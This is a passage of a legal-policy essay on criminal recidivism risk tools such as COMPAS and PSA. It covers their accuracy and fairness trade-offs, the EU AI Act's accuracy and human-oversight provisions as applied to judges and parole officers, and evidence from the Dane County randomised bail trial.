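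Measuring calibration would expose such doubling. A tool is well calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 30 per cent risk, about 30 per cent reoffend. COMPAS reports a score rather than a percentage, but counts from Engel and colleagues' test set show how often people in each score range reoffended. The rate was 17 per cent for scores of 1 to 3, 37 per cent for scores of 4 to 6, and 50 per cent for scores of 7 or more. Higher scores did go with more reoffending, but half the people in the top group did not reoffend, which may surprise a judge who reads the words "high risk".

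Good calibration is not enough either. A tool that gave every defendant a 36 per cent risk would have been almost perfectly calibrated for this test set, but useless to courts because it would not distinguish between defendants.

These results hold only for people like those in the test. A tool's score can drop in another country, as OxRec's did in the Netherlands, and at the time of the Loomis case nobody had yet checked COMPAS on people in Wisconsin. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that a test set can be representative of each sex and each ethnic group and still contain too few people from a particular combination, such as black women, to show how well the tool works for them. They also want providers to report the margin of error. With 1,440 people, chance alone can shift an accuracy of 64 per cent by about two and a half points in either direction.

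### Who should weigh one error against the other

Every threshold implies a view of how bad one error is relative to the other. If a needless detention and a missed reoffender are equally bad, a court that wants to do the least harm should jail someone only when the risk is above 50 per cent. If a missed reoffender is three times as bad, the court should jail above 25 per cent. In general, if a missed reoffender is *k* times as bad as a needless detention, the right threshold is a risk of 1/(1 + *k*). A court that thought one needless detention as bad as ten missed reoffenders would require a risk of 91 per cent. When Engel and colleagues converted COMPAS's raw results into percentages, the highest was 84.4 per cent, so this court would jail nobody based on the score.

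In Engel and colleagues' test set, lowering the threshold from 7 to 4 catches 202 more reoffenders and jails 338 more people who would not have reoffended, or about 1.7 needless detentions for each extra reoffender caught. Statistics cannot settle whether that trade-off is acceptable. Engel and colleagues argue that in a democracy the decision belongs to the legislature, or to the courts where the constitution gives them that power. A software company has no mandate to make it. Requiring the greatest possible accuracy does not avoid the choice, because it means treating a missed reoffender and a needless detention as equally bad.

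To show that the balance can change, they built a corrected model. For each possible threshold, they trained a small neural network to predict when following COMPAS would be a mistake. Each network received the COMPAS prediction and facts from the defendant's record, such as age and previous arrests, but not ethnicity. The results were much the same for every starting threshold. On average, the corrected model would have released 761 of the 926 people who did not reoffend and jailed 201 of the 514 who did.

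The model therefore produces 165 false positives and 313 false negatives, an accuracy of 66.8 per cent. Compared with COMPAS at a threshold of 7, it would lead to 74 fewer needless detentions but miss 38 more reoffenders. Compared with releasing everyone, it classifies only 36 more of the 1,440 people correctly, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance.

Engel and colleagues offer this model as proof that a legislature could choose a ratio between the two errors and have programmers build it in. They do not recommend it over COMPAS. It misses three in five reoffenders, and they accept that a court may find that too many. Because its results barely depend on the starting threshold, a judge who wanted to be more cautious could not do so by lowering the threshold. The model is also a neural network, which a defendant would find harder to follow than a short published formula.

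Some people also object to the broader proposal because they hold that the state may never trade one person's liberty against another's safety at any fixed rate, a view that Engel and colleagues acknowledge. Legislators may also prefer to leave the matter to judges, who have always weighed these errors case by case, without numbers. But once a court adopts a threshold, someone has set a rate, and it is better for the public to know who set it and what it is.

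The paper concerns American law and does not discuss the AI Act. Article 15 would require the provider of COMPAS to state the tool's accuracy and name the measure used. It would not require the provider to tell a court how many needless detentions to expect at each threshold, or to ask a legislature which threshold it wants.

### Better than what?

Whether 65 per cent is an appropriate level of accuracy depends on the alternatives. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with untrained people. They paid 400 people online to predict whether real defendants from Broward County would reoffend within two years. Each participant judged 50 defendants from short descriptions that gave a few facts, including sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. On average, participants were right 62 per cent of the time, against 65 per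 cent for COMPAS.

Dressel and Farid also built a formula with two inputs, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, which has 137 inputs. This is a more serious problem for the company than the result with volunteers, because a court could print such a formula on a single sheet of paper and use it at almost no cost.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with accuracy of 64 per cent for people and 65 per cent for COMPAS. But they suspected that the original set-up had helped the volunteers by telling them after every answer whether they had been right. Judges seldom get such prompt feedback, and often get none. The researchers therefore ran further tests with and without feedback, using 645 participants and four data sets. Two of the data sets came from another tool, the LSI-R, which also covers factors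 such as work and drug use.

In the three new datasets, the algorithms did better than people. The gap was widest when reoffending was rare and participants received no feedback. For violent reoffending in Broward County, participants were right only 60 per cent of the time, against 89 per cent for COMPAS. They greatly overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had told them how few people reoffended. Predicting that nobody would reoffend is also right about 89 per cent of the time, so the gap reflects the participants' pessimism more than the quality of the software.

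Rankings provide a fairer comparison. In one LSI-R data set, Lin and colleagues gave participants ten extra facts about each person and no feedback. The half of the group that participants considered riskiest contained 58 per cent of the reoffenders, little better than the 50 per cent expected from a random choice. The half that the LSI-R ranked as riskiest contained 74 per cent, and the half ranked as riskiest by a standard statistical model that the researchers built contained 80 per cent. The extra facts improved the statistical model's rankings but hardly improved the participants' rankings.

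Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these findings. Neither experiment tested judges, who have legal training and see whole case files. How well judges decide when given a score is also a separate question. Still, the two papers suggest that statistical predictions can often be more accurate than intuition, and that the statistics need not be complicated.

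Legal scholars writing on the draft Act have used this kind of evidence to suggest that the legislature could require a provider to show that its tool predicts significantly better than a simple model, and better than people do. COMPAS would probably fail the first comparison on the Broward County data.

CERRE proposes a lower standard. It infers from a recital of the final Act, under which accuracy should reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", that a system should be at least as accurate as the average person doing the same task. If an ordinary technical system already does better than people, the new system should be at least as accurate as that system. A provider could offer a less accurate product only by proving that it had other benefits important enough to society. CERRE considers whether an AI system should have to be more accurate than the alternatives by some margin,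 to make up for added risks such as opacity, but reads the Act as requiring only that it be as accurate as they are.

The higher standard is easier to justify for reoffending scores. When a court replaces a simple public formula with a complex secret one, the defendant loses something valuable, and equal accuracy does not make up for that loss.

Either test needs a human benchmark, which is hard to find in criminal justice. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether a system should match the average human or the best one, and whether it must win on every measure or only on one. A judge's accuracy is also hard to measure. When a judge jails someone, nobody can observe what that person would have done if free, so needless detentions never show up as mistakes. If the provider may choose the measure on which its tool beats the judge, the comparison leaves in place the ambiguity it was supposed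 to remove.

### Why a score cannot be fair to two groups in every sense

The figures so far cover all defendants together. ProPublica's best-known finding, recounted in *Algorithmic fairness*, was that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher-risk, while white reoffenders were almost twice as likely as black ones to have been rated low-risk. Northpointe's researchers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, so a given score meant much the same for both groups.

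The arithmetic allows both sides to be right. In a hypothetical example, 52 of the 100 people in group A reoffend, and 40 of the 100 in group B do. A tool rates everyone as high or low risk. In both groups, 60 per cent of those rated high risk reoffend and 20 per cent of those rated low risk do, so the labels mean the same for each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 80 people, of whom 48 reoffend | 50 people, of whom 30 reoffend |
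| Rated low | 20 people, of whom 4 reoffend | 50 people, of whom 10 reoffend |
| False positive rate | 32 of 48 (67%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| False negative rate | 4 of 52 (8%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

A harmless person in group A is twice as likely to be rated high-risk as a harmless person in group B, even though the label is equally reliable for both groups. The tool has to rate more people in group A as high-risk because more of them reoffend, and some of the additional people rated high-risk are harmless.

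Suppose the provider equalises the error rates, so that in both groups the tool wrongly flags a third of harmless people and misses a quarter of reoffenders. Nothing changes for group B, but in group A the tool now rates 55 people as high, and 39 of them reoffend. The label "high" now means a risk of 71 per cent in group A and 60 per cent in group B, so a judge who treats it as the same for everyone is mistaken.

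The link between the measures is exact. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *m* the false negative rate. Then:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but a different *p*, their false positive rates must differ, except in special cases such as a tool that never makes mistakes. Better programming cannot remove this difference.

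The real groups in Broward County differ much as the imaginary ones do. Figures in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* show that 2,036 of 3,696 African American defendants (55 per cent) reoffended within two years, compared with 1,435 of 3,518 other defendants (41 per cent). The corrected model from Engel and colleagues reduced needless detentions in both groups but did not close the gap between black and white defendants.

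One way to equalise the errors is to use a separate threshold for each group. A court might then jail a man from one group and release a man from the other with the same score. Many people would call this discrimination, but they would also object to a single threshold if it sent harmless members of one group to jail more often than harmless members of the other.

Sex raises the same problem. In the same figures, 51 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women reoffended, so a tool that ignored sex would tend to overstate the risk for women. The court in the Loomis case accepted the use of gender because it made the scores more accurate. A man could still object that his score is higher because of what other men have done.

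Under the Act, providers must document how accurate a system is for the specific groups on which deployers will use it. This should reveal such gaps, but the legislators did not specify which kind of equality a provider must aim for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also point out that the Act explicitly requires separate results by group but not by type of error. A provider could report that its tool is 65 per cent accurate for both black and white defendants, and leave out that its mistakes mostly harm black defendants and mostly benefit white ones.

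### Arrest records as a measure of crime

All of these tests depend on what the researchers counted as reoffending. Engel and colleagues counted new charges. Lin and colleagues counted new arrests in three of the four data sets they used and returns to prison in the fourth. None of these is the same as committing a crime, because many offenders are never caught and police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing wrong. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that they had to trust the records on this point, as must anyone who studies COMPAS.

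Uneven policing does more damage than random gaps in the records, which would only make the results less precise. For example, two districts might each have 1,000 people on release, of whom 400 commit a new crime. If officers arrest half of these offenders in the heavily policed district and a quarter in the other, the records will show 200 reoffenders in the first district and 100 in the second. A tool that learns from these records will rate people in the first district as twice as likely to reoffend, although the true rates are the same.

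Testing will not reveal the mistake, because the test data come from the same arrests. The tool predicts a risk of 20 per cent in one district and 10 per cent in the other, and both figures match the records, so the provider can report excellent calibration. Article 10 requires data to be free of errors and complete, but a provider could argue that its arrest records meet this standard if they list every arrest correctly.

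Other definitions of reoffending also have problems. Counting only convictions would exclude some innocent people, but it would also miss more offenders. Counting only violent crime would come closer to what judges fear most, but so few people reoffend violently that overall accuracy becomes almost meaningless, as the 89 per cent figure shows.

The share of mistaken detentions also depends on how long reoffending is counted. Under American federal law, a judge considering detention before trial must ask whether the defendant would be dangerous if released until the trial, but the Florida data cover two years. If the trial comes sooner, fewer people will have had time to reoffend, and more of the detentions will have been needless than the table above suggests. For defendants who went to jail, the two years begin on release. Engel and colleagues note that jail may have deterred or reformed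 some of them, so some people counted as false positives may have been dangerous when the tool scored them.

### Why "appropriate" has to vary, and what the final Act adds

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues criticize how little guidance exists, but agree that no uniform measure or threshold can work for every use the Act covers. They point out that even one system may need different standards depending on how it is used. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups for high-risk patients should be better than the dermatologist, but a lower standard may be enough if it only gives family doctors a second opinion.

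Likewise, no single level of accuracy is appropriate for every use of a reoffending score. If a prison offered counselling to everyone who scored 4 or more, a false positive would take up some staff time and perhaps an afternoon of the prisoner's. If a judge jailed people at the same threshold, hundreds who posed no danger would lose their liberty.

CERRE adds that general standards could be so strict that they keep useful systems off the market, or so lenient that they protect nobody. It therefore favours separate standards for each area of risk that specify suitable measures and test methods and, where possible, thresholds.

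Such standards would suit reoffending scores. A needless detention does the same harm whichever company sold the software, so two tools that courts use for the same decision could face the same tests.

The final Act moves slightly in that direction. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology authorities, which specialise in measurement, to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies". A benchmark is a shared test that lets people compare systems. For reoffending scores, it could be a common set of records on which every provider had to report the same types of error rate. But the Commission only has to encourage benchmarks, and the article does not oblige providers to use them. In 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it was still uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

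Providers must still declare their levels of accuracy and chosen measures in the instructions for use. The EU AI Act's *Recital 74* urges them to do so clearly and without "misleading statements". A regulator could use this against a company that advertised an accuracy of 89 per cent without mentioning that predicting no one will reoffend would be just as accurate. However, a recital only guides interpretation and creates no duty. The final Act also requires providers to justify their choice of measures in the technical documentation. This is the most useful of these provisions because it forces a company to explain why it counted errors as it did. But the explanation goes into a file for the authorities, and the Act gives neither the judge nor the defendant a right to read it.

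## Human oversight: what Article 14 asks of people

Even a tool with correctly reported accuracy figures will misjudge some of the people it scores, and the proposal relies on a person to notice the errors. Under Article 14, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The article lists five things an overseer must be able to do, from understanding the system to stopping it. It does not specify whether the overseer has to look at every score, or who in a court or parole board should be the overseer.

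### A duty on the designer

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design the system, including with suitable screens and controls, so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The provider complies if oversight is possible, whether or not anyone carries it out. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a legal preprint, likewise reads the article as requiring that a human can override the system, but not that a human is present.

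It is hard to establish what the word "effectively" adds to Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may achieve little, and experiments, which are expensive because people oversee AI in many settings. For a parole tool, a checklist might confirm that the screen has an override button and that the manual warns against over-reliance. An experiment might give parole officers a batch of files in which some scores are wrong and count how many of the errors they catch. A tool could pass the checklist and fail the experiment, and Article 14 does not specify which result counts.

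Article 14(3) allows two kinds of oversight measure. The provider can build a measure into the product, such as a screen that withholds the score until an officer has confirmed the facts behind it. It can also identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that officers spend at least half an hour on each file. Either kind is enough, so a provider may be able to leave most of the work to the prison or court by printing recommendations in the manual.

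The final Act adds that oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) calls proportionality the decisive criterion in the negotiations. For reoffending scores, the grave risk to the prisoner is a reason for strict oversight, but a provider could argue for less because the software only produces a number and so has little autonomy.

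### The five abilities

Suppose a man serving a sentence for burglary applies for parole. A tool estimates a 45 per cent chance that he will reoffend within two years, and the parole board treats 40 per cent or more as high. A parole officer must decide whether to release him. Article 14(4) lists what the oversight measures should enable her to do.

**Understanding the system.** The proposal requires the officer overseeing a system to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation for anomalies. Read literally, this would require her to know the training data, the statistical method and the formula, which nobody outside the company could know for COMPAS. OxRec's published formula would help her, but she would also need to know how well the tool works in her own country. Read loosely, the phrase might only require her to have studied the manual. Legislators evidently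 saw the difficulty, because the EU AI Act's *Article 14* now requires overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". An officer can realistically meet that standard, but in practice the provider, who writes the instructions, will often decide which limitations are relevant.

The officer must remain aware of **automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article applies this especially to systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, such as reoffending scores. But it requires only awareness, so a provider could argue that a warning on the screen is enough. Experiments can test whether officers who know about the tendency can resist it.

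**Interpret the output correctly.** If the tool is well calibrated, "45 per cent" means that about 45 in every 100 people with the man's recorded characteristics reoffended, and "reoffended" may only mean that police arrested them. It does not mean that he will probably commit a violent crime, or that he has decided to offend. Training can teach an officer what the figure means, but it cannot teach her the correct answer to whether 45 per cent is too high for release, because that depends on how bad a needless refusal is compared with a new burglary. The word "correctly" implies that the whole task has a right answer, when only part of it does.

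The officer must be able to **disregard or override the output** "in any particular situation". This is technically easy, since she can write a different decision from the one the score suggests, but she also needs the authority and a reason to do so. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, identify three benefits that people expect from human oversight: correcting errors, making a person answerable, and bringing in empathy for someone's circumstances. Each could lead the officer to override the 45 per cent score. She might find a mistake in the file, be unwilling to defend the refusal as her own decision, or learn that the man committed his burglaries while addicted to a drug he no longer takes. Article 14 lets her act on such reasons but does not require her to, even if she is sure that the score is wrong.

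Article 14 asks that the people overseeing a system be able to stop it. The proposal mentions a "stop" button, and the final Act adds that the system should come to a halt "in a safe state". This suits a robot or a power plant, but once a risk score has been produced there is nothing left to halt, so stopping the system must mean taking it out of use. A parole officer seldom has the power to do that for the whole prison service, but her managers do. Under Article 29, the deployer must suspend a system that presents a serious risk.

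Article 14(5) of the proposal bars a deployer from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, until at least two people have confirmed it. The final Act requires at least two people to confirm the match separately, but lifts that requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The proposal contains no two-person rule for reoffending scores. Two officers can compare a photograph with a face and see that the software is wrong, but they cannot tell from a file that a risk of 45 per cent should have been 30. A second reader might still catch a wrong entry or an unthinking decision.

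### What, when and by whom

Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, divides the requirement into three questions: what people must oversee, when they must do it, and who they are. The answers in the draft Act are incomplete.

Article 14 covers both the system as a whole and its individual outputs. The officer can deal with an individual output because she has the man's file and can talk to him. If the tool overstates the risk for everyone from one district, she is unlikely to notice, because the fault shows only when someone compares many cases. The two jobs call for different skills, and a prison service that assigns only one may wrongly believe it has complied.

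Article 14 requires only that people can oversee the system "during the period in which" it is in use, which may be several years. Someone could check each score as it appears or review a month's scores together. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) adds a third possibility, in which people set limits in advance and revise them from experience. A parole board might, for example, forbid the use of the tool for anyone under 21. All three can reduce risk, but only a check before the score takes effect can save a particular prisoner from being wrongly refused parole, because a monthly review would find the error after the refusal.

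Article 14 describes the people who do this work only as those "to whom human oversight is assigned". They could be the parole officer, her manager or a statistician at the ministry. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into a list of questions for companies that use language models in hiring, including who is responsible for oversight, at which stages they intervene, and what information they receive in each case. Companies would not need such a list five years after the proposal if the article answered these questions.

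Under the proposal, the provider identifies the oversight measures before the sale. Enqvist warns against trusting providers too much with this task. A company that sells risk scores as a way to save time has little reason to recommend that officers spend an hour checking each one.

### Approving each decision or stepping in

The phrase "human in the loop" can describe two different roles, which Baum and Laux call constitutive and corrective. In a constitutive role, which they compare to a gate, a person must act before the process can go ahead. A prison officer has this role if software releases nobody until she signs, even if she signs carelessly. In a corrective role, which they compare to a switch, the process runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The officer has this role if the software automatically moves prisoners to a stricter regime unless she objects within a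 day.

The Commission had considered both. In its 2020 White Paper on AI, as Griesel and Matschak recount, it listed several possible forms of oversight:

- a person reviews and validates each output before it takes effect;
- the output takes effect at once, and a person can review it afterwards;
- a person monitors the system as it runs and can intervene or switch it off;
- the designers build in limits, such as a point at which the system must hand over to a human.

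Article 14 does not require any one of these. A Commission policy document published with the proposal in 2021 was firmer about law enforcement, migration and asylum, where AI was never to make decisions on its own and a human should always have the final word. Article 14 does not include that commitment.

Baum and Laux conclude that the article calls for the corrective role. Its wording supports them, since a person monitors, overrides or stops a process that can run without her. They add that an officer who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without thinking, is part of the process but does not oversee it.

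Their reading needs a qualification for risk scores. The warning about automation bias in Article 14(4) mentions "decisions to be taken by natural persons", so the drafters also had in mind people who already decide each case. Baum and Laux accept that the person's role depends on which process one looks at. The tool produces its 45 per cent score without the parole officer, so she can only correct it. But the man cannot go free until she decides, so she is a necessary part of the parole decision. Article 14 obliges the provider to support her in correcting scores, while other laws determine whether a human must make the parole decision at all.

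### How data protection law differs

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. Lawyers commonly read it as requiring a person to approve the decision before it takes effect. For police, prisons and criminal courts, the equivalent is Article 11 of Directive 2016/680, which prohibits such automated decisions unless EU or national law authorises them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention.

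According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, human oversight in data protection law typically relates to human dignity, while in Article 14 of the proposal it serves to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Protecting dignity would entitle a prisoner to have a person consider his case even if a machine would be more accurate, whereas reducing risk requires a person only where she makes the outcome safer.

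The prisoner can invoke his data protection rights himself, but he has no direct claim under Article 14, which is an obligation on the company that made the tool.

Baum and Laux consider Article 14 potentially the stronger safeguard, because the wording of Article 22 requires only that a person took part, and a rubber stamp might satisfy it. Case law has made it harder for a rubber stamp to suffice. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, if a parole board almost always followed the tool, a prisoner could argue that the decision was automated. The case concerned lending and the GDPR, so a criminal court would still have to decide whether the reasoning applies to the directive.

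### Three ways to use one score

A parole board that wants both a human decision and a statistical estimate has to decide how to combine them. Legal scholarship on the draft Act distinguishes optional, benchmark and feedback arrangements. Suppose the man with the 45 per cent score has completed drug treatment and has a job offer, but the tool's data include neither fact. An officer who had seen only the file would put his risk at 25 per cent.

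Under the **optional** approach, each officer decides whether to use the score and how much weight to give it. One officer distrusts the tool because it was developed abroad, so she ignores it and releases the man based on her own estimate of 25 per cent. A colleague who trusts statistics accepts the tool's score of 45 per cent and refuses to release him. This approach respects professional judgement, but the man's freedom depends on which officer gets his file.

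Under the **benchmark** approach, the officer starts from the score, here 45 per cent, and may depart from it. She lowers it to account for the treatment and the job. Psychologists have found that people tend to adjust too little from a starting figure (anchoring), so she might stop at 41 and refuse parole. The board can issue guidelines on when to depart from the score, to make officers more consistent. It can also require them to explain each departure and then study the explanations for patterns. But if officers have to explain only departures, following the score is less work.

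Under the **feedback** approach, the officer writes down her own estimate before she sees the tool's score. Her estimate is 25 per cent and the tool's is 45, so she rereads the file. She finds two breaches of earlier release conditions that she had overlooked, and realises that the tool has not counted the treatment or the job. She settles on 33 per cent and releases him under supervision.

So the same man with the same score is free or in prison depending on the arrangement. All three arrangements can satisfy Article 14, because in each the officer can disregard the score and can be trained to be aware of automation bias. A deployer could switch between them without changing the software.

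The man in this example fares best under the feedback approach, but not every prisoner would. An officer inclined to judge a prisoner harshly may do him less harm if she has to start from a moderate score. If officers overestimate risk, as Lin and colleagues' volunteers did, an approach based on their first impressions could keep more harmless people in prison than the benchmark approach would. Still, the optional approach is the hardest to defend, because it provides no common starting point and no routine check on the officer's reasons.

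### What deployers have to do

The deployer largely decides which of these arrangements to use, yet the proposal gave deployers almost no oversight duties. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found it strange that the proposal placed no oversight obligation directly on deployers. A prison service, for example, only had to follow the provider's instruction manual. If a provider willing to take legal risks wrote a manual that did not require rigorous oversight, the prison service could follow it without being liable.

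A stricter draft, leaked before publication, required providers to specify organisational measures ensuring that overseers could decide not to use a system or its output "without any reason to fear negative consequences", and obliged deployers to follow those measures. In the published proposal, the Commission instead stressed the deployer's discretion to organise its own staff and resources. It mentioned the overseers' "competence, training and authority" only in a recital.

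In the final Act, legislators moved those words into a binding rule on deployers, Article 26(2), and added that overseers must have the necessary support. A prison service could no longer give the tool to an untrained recruit, or to an assistant who is not allowed to disagree with it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes using competent people as the deployer's only explicit oversight obligation, and contrasts it with the more detailed design rules for providers.

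The four conditions are vague. "Training" covers both an hour's online course and a week of statistics classes. "Support" could include enough time to read the file, but Article 26 sets no minimum, and Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the lack of rules on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

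Legislators also did not restore the leaked draft's protection against negative consequences. "Authority" arguably implies some protection, since an officer who loses a promotion whenever she overrides the tool hardly has authority over it. But she can be under pressure to follow the tool even if no rule penalises her for overriding it. The newspapers may blame her if she releases a man against the score and he commits a burglary, whereas nobody will know she made a mistake if she follows the score and keeps a harmless man in prison. An officer who wants to protect her career therefore has a reason to accept high scores, even when she has the formal power to reject them.

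If oversight fails, the prisoner may have to seek compensation under national law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that affected people could cite a deployer's duties in such claims. The Commission had proposed a directive on AI liability that would have adapted civil procedure to the difficulty of proving what an AI system did. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 and has not replaced it.

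### Judges as overseers

*Judges-in-the-loop?* examines the skills, motivations and biases that judges bring to overseeing risk assessment tools, and finds the task too big for them alone. A court that buys such a tool may still assign its oversight to the judges who use it, because judges are in some ways ideal overseers. They have legal training, hear both sides, must usually give reasons, and have more authority to reject a score than almost any other official.

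Part of the difficulty is that a judge sees too few cases to tell whether a tool is accurate. Suppose a tool reports a risk of 50 per cent for people whose true risk is 40 per cent. If a judge releases 20 of them, she should expect eight to reoffend, rather than the ten the tool predicts. Chance alone can easily shift the number by two, so she could not detect the error even if someone told her of every new offence. Across 2,000 releases, the expected numbers are 800 and 1,000, and chance would seldom shift either by more than about 50, so a national office could detect the error.

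A different problem is that judicial independence protects a judge from instructions about how to decide a case, and the weight she gives a score is part of her decision. A court administration can train her in statistics, but if it told her to start from the score or to explain every departure from it, she could object that it was interfering. If the administration leaves her free to decide how to use the score, the court has the optional approach. According to AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, judges may then use their discretion so differently that people receive unequal justice and the courts lose the consistency that automation was meant to bring.

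Monitoring how judges use scores is just as delicate. The administration could record how often each judge departs from the scores, to check whether judges are accepting them without scrutiny. A judge who never departs from them in a thousand cases probably deserves a closer look. But the same records would also identify judges who depart often, and if the government controls promotions, those judges may feel pressure to conform. Legislators could reduce this danger by giving the figures to an independent judicial council, or by publishing them only for the court as a whole.

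Responsibility is even less clear when a probation service runs the tool and sends the court a report. As the deployer, the service must assign oversight, but it can assign it only to its own staff and has no power to train the judge. The judge may be the last person who could catch a mistake, yet have no oversight role under the Act. If so, she has no claim to the training and support that Article 26 guarantees to overseers.

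Even when a court formally appoints a judge as overseer, she has to check a process in which she takes part. Baum and Laux regard this as a conflict of roles, because involvement in a decision gives a person knowledge of the case but can leave her too close to the decision to criticise it. In their account, a judge reasons separately from the software and combines her conclusion with its reoffending score at the end. This is accurate for the feedback approach, but under the benchmark approach she starts from the score and must then check a number that has already shaped her view of the defendant.

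They suggest two remedies. Designers can make disagreement visible, for instance by having the software show where the judge's assessment differs from an independent benchmark. Institutions can divide the work into layers, so that one person checks individual decisions, another looks for patterns across them, and a third verifies compliance with the law. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) goes further, arguing that responsibility should not rest solely with judges, who may not fully control the systems they use, and proposing dedicated oversight bodies involved in both design and review.

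Such a body could compare thousands of scores, question the provider and recommend that a court stop using a tool. But it would not be at the hearing, so it could not know that an appeal court had quashed one man's old conviction or that he had found a job the week before. Defendants need both kinds of overseer. Article 26 allows a court to appoint both, but a court may also comply by appointing only the judge.

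## What happens when judges oversee risk scores

Human oversight protects defendants only if the overseer tends to reject wrong scores and accept right ones. Researchers have studied whether judges do this, mostly in the United States and often with scores used in bail decisions. The best evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where court staff showed judges a score in about half of cases and withheld it in the rest.

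### A randomised trial in Dane County

After an arrest in Dane County, a judicial officer holds a short hearing to decide how the person can get out of jail until the case is over. The officer mainly chooses between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the person must pay before leaving. Neither choice settles whether the person goes free. Some people pay their bail and leave, and some with a signature bond stay in jail because another authority, such as the immigration service, wants them held.

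In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of how a risk score affects real judges' decisions. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age and criminal history but not race or gender. The PSA rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags people with a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail. Judges may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

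Clerks calculated the PSA for every case, but gave the judge a printout with the ratings, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the case number was even. A court employee issued the numbers in order of arrival and prosecutors could not influence them, so the defendants in even and odd cases should have been alike. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or past.

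*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases, about 40 per cent of those in the trial.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Score and judge both favoured a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Score and judge both favoured cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Score favoured cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
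| Score favoured a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total cases | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges in the trial agreed with the score about 70 per cent of the time when they could not see it. A common summary mistakes this figure for how often they followed the score. Many cases are easy, and a judge and a formula will reach the same answer separately. Seeing the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. A court administrator who looked only at the right-hand column would see agreement in three cases out of four and might suspect the judges of rubber-stamping, although they would have made most of the same decisions without the software.

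Judges rejected harsh recommendations much more often than lenient ones. When they could see that the formula recommended cash bail, they chose a signature bond in 162 of 335 cases (48%). When it recommended a signature bond, they required cash bail in 70 of 613 cases (11%).

### Whether the score prevented mistakes

In this trial, a false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Researchers can count the false negatives but not the false positives, just as they cannot count needless detentions.

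Randomisation lets researchers measure the change in false positives without knowing how many there were. In Imai and colleagues' preliminary data, judges without the score gave signature bonds to 494 people who committed no new crime, or 52.4 per cent of the group. Judges with the score did so for 503 people, or 53.1 per cent. Because the groups were alike, the share of people who would have committed no crime on a signature bond should be the same in both. If judges with the score gave signature bonds to 0.7 percentage points more of these people, they must have needlessly demanded cash from 0.7 points fewer.

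False negatives also fell, from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Using a slightly updated version of the data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in false positives, false negatives or total mistakes, whether they looked at missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

Imai and colleagues had seen hints that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men. For example, judges required non-white women to post cash in 17 of 81 cases without the score and 6 of 73 with it. Groups this small provide only weak evidence, and the later analysis found no significant change in mistakes for either sex.

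A trial of this size could also have missed a modest benefit. When about 28 per cent of people commit a new crime, two groups of 945 are enough to reliably detect a change of around six percentage points, but not a change of one or two.

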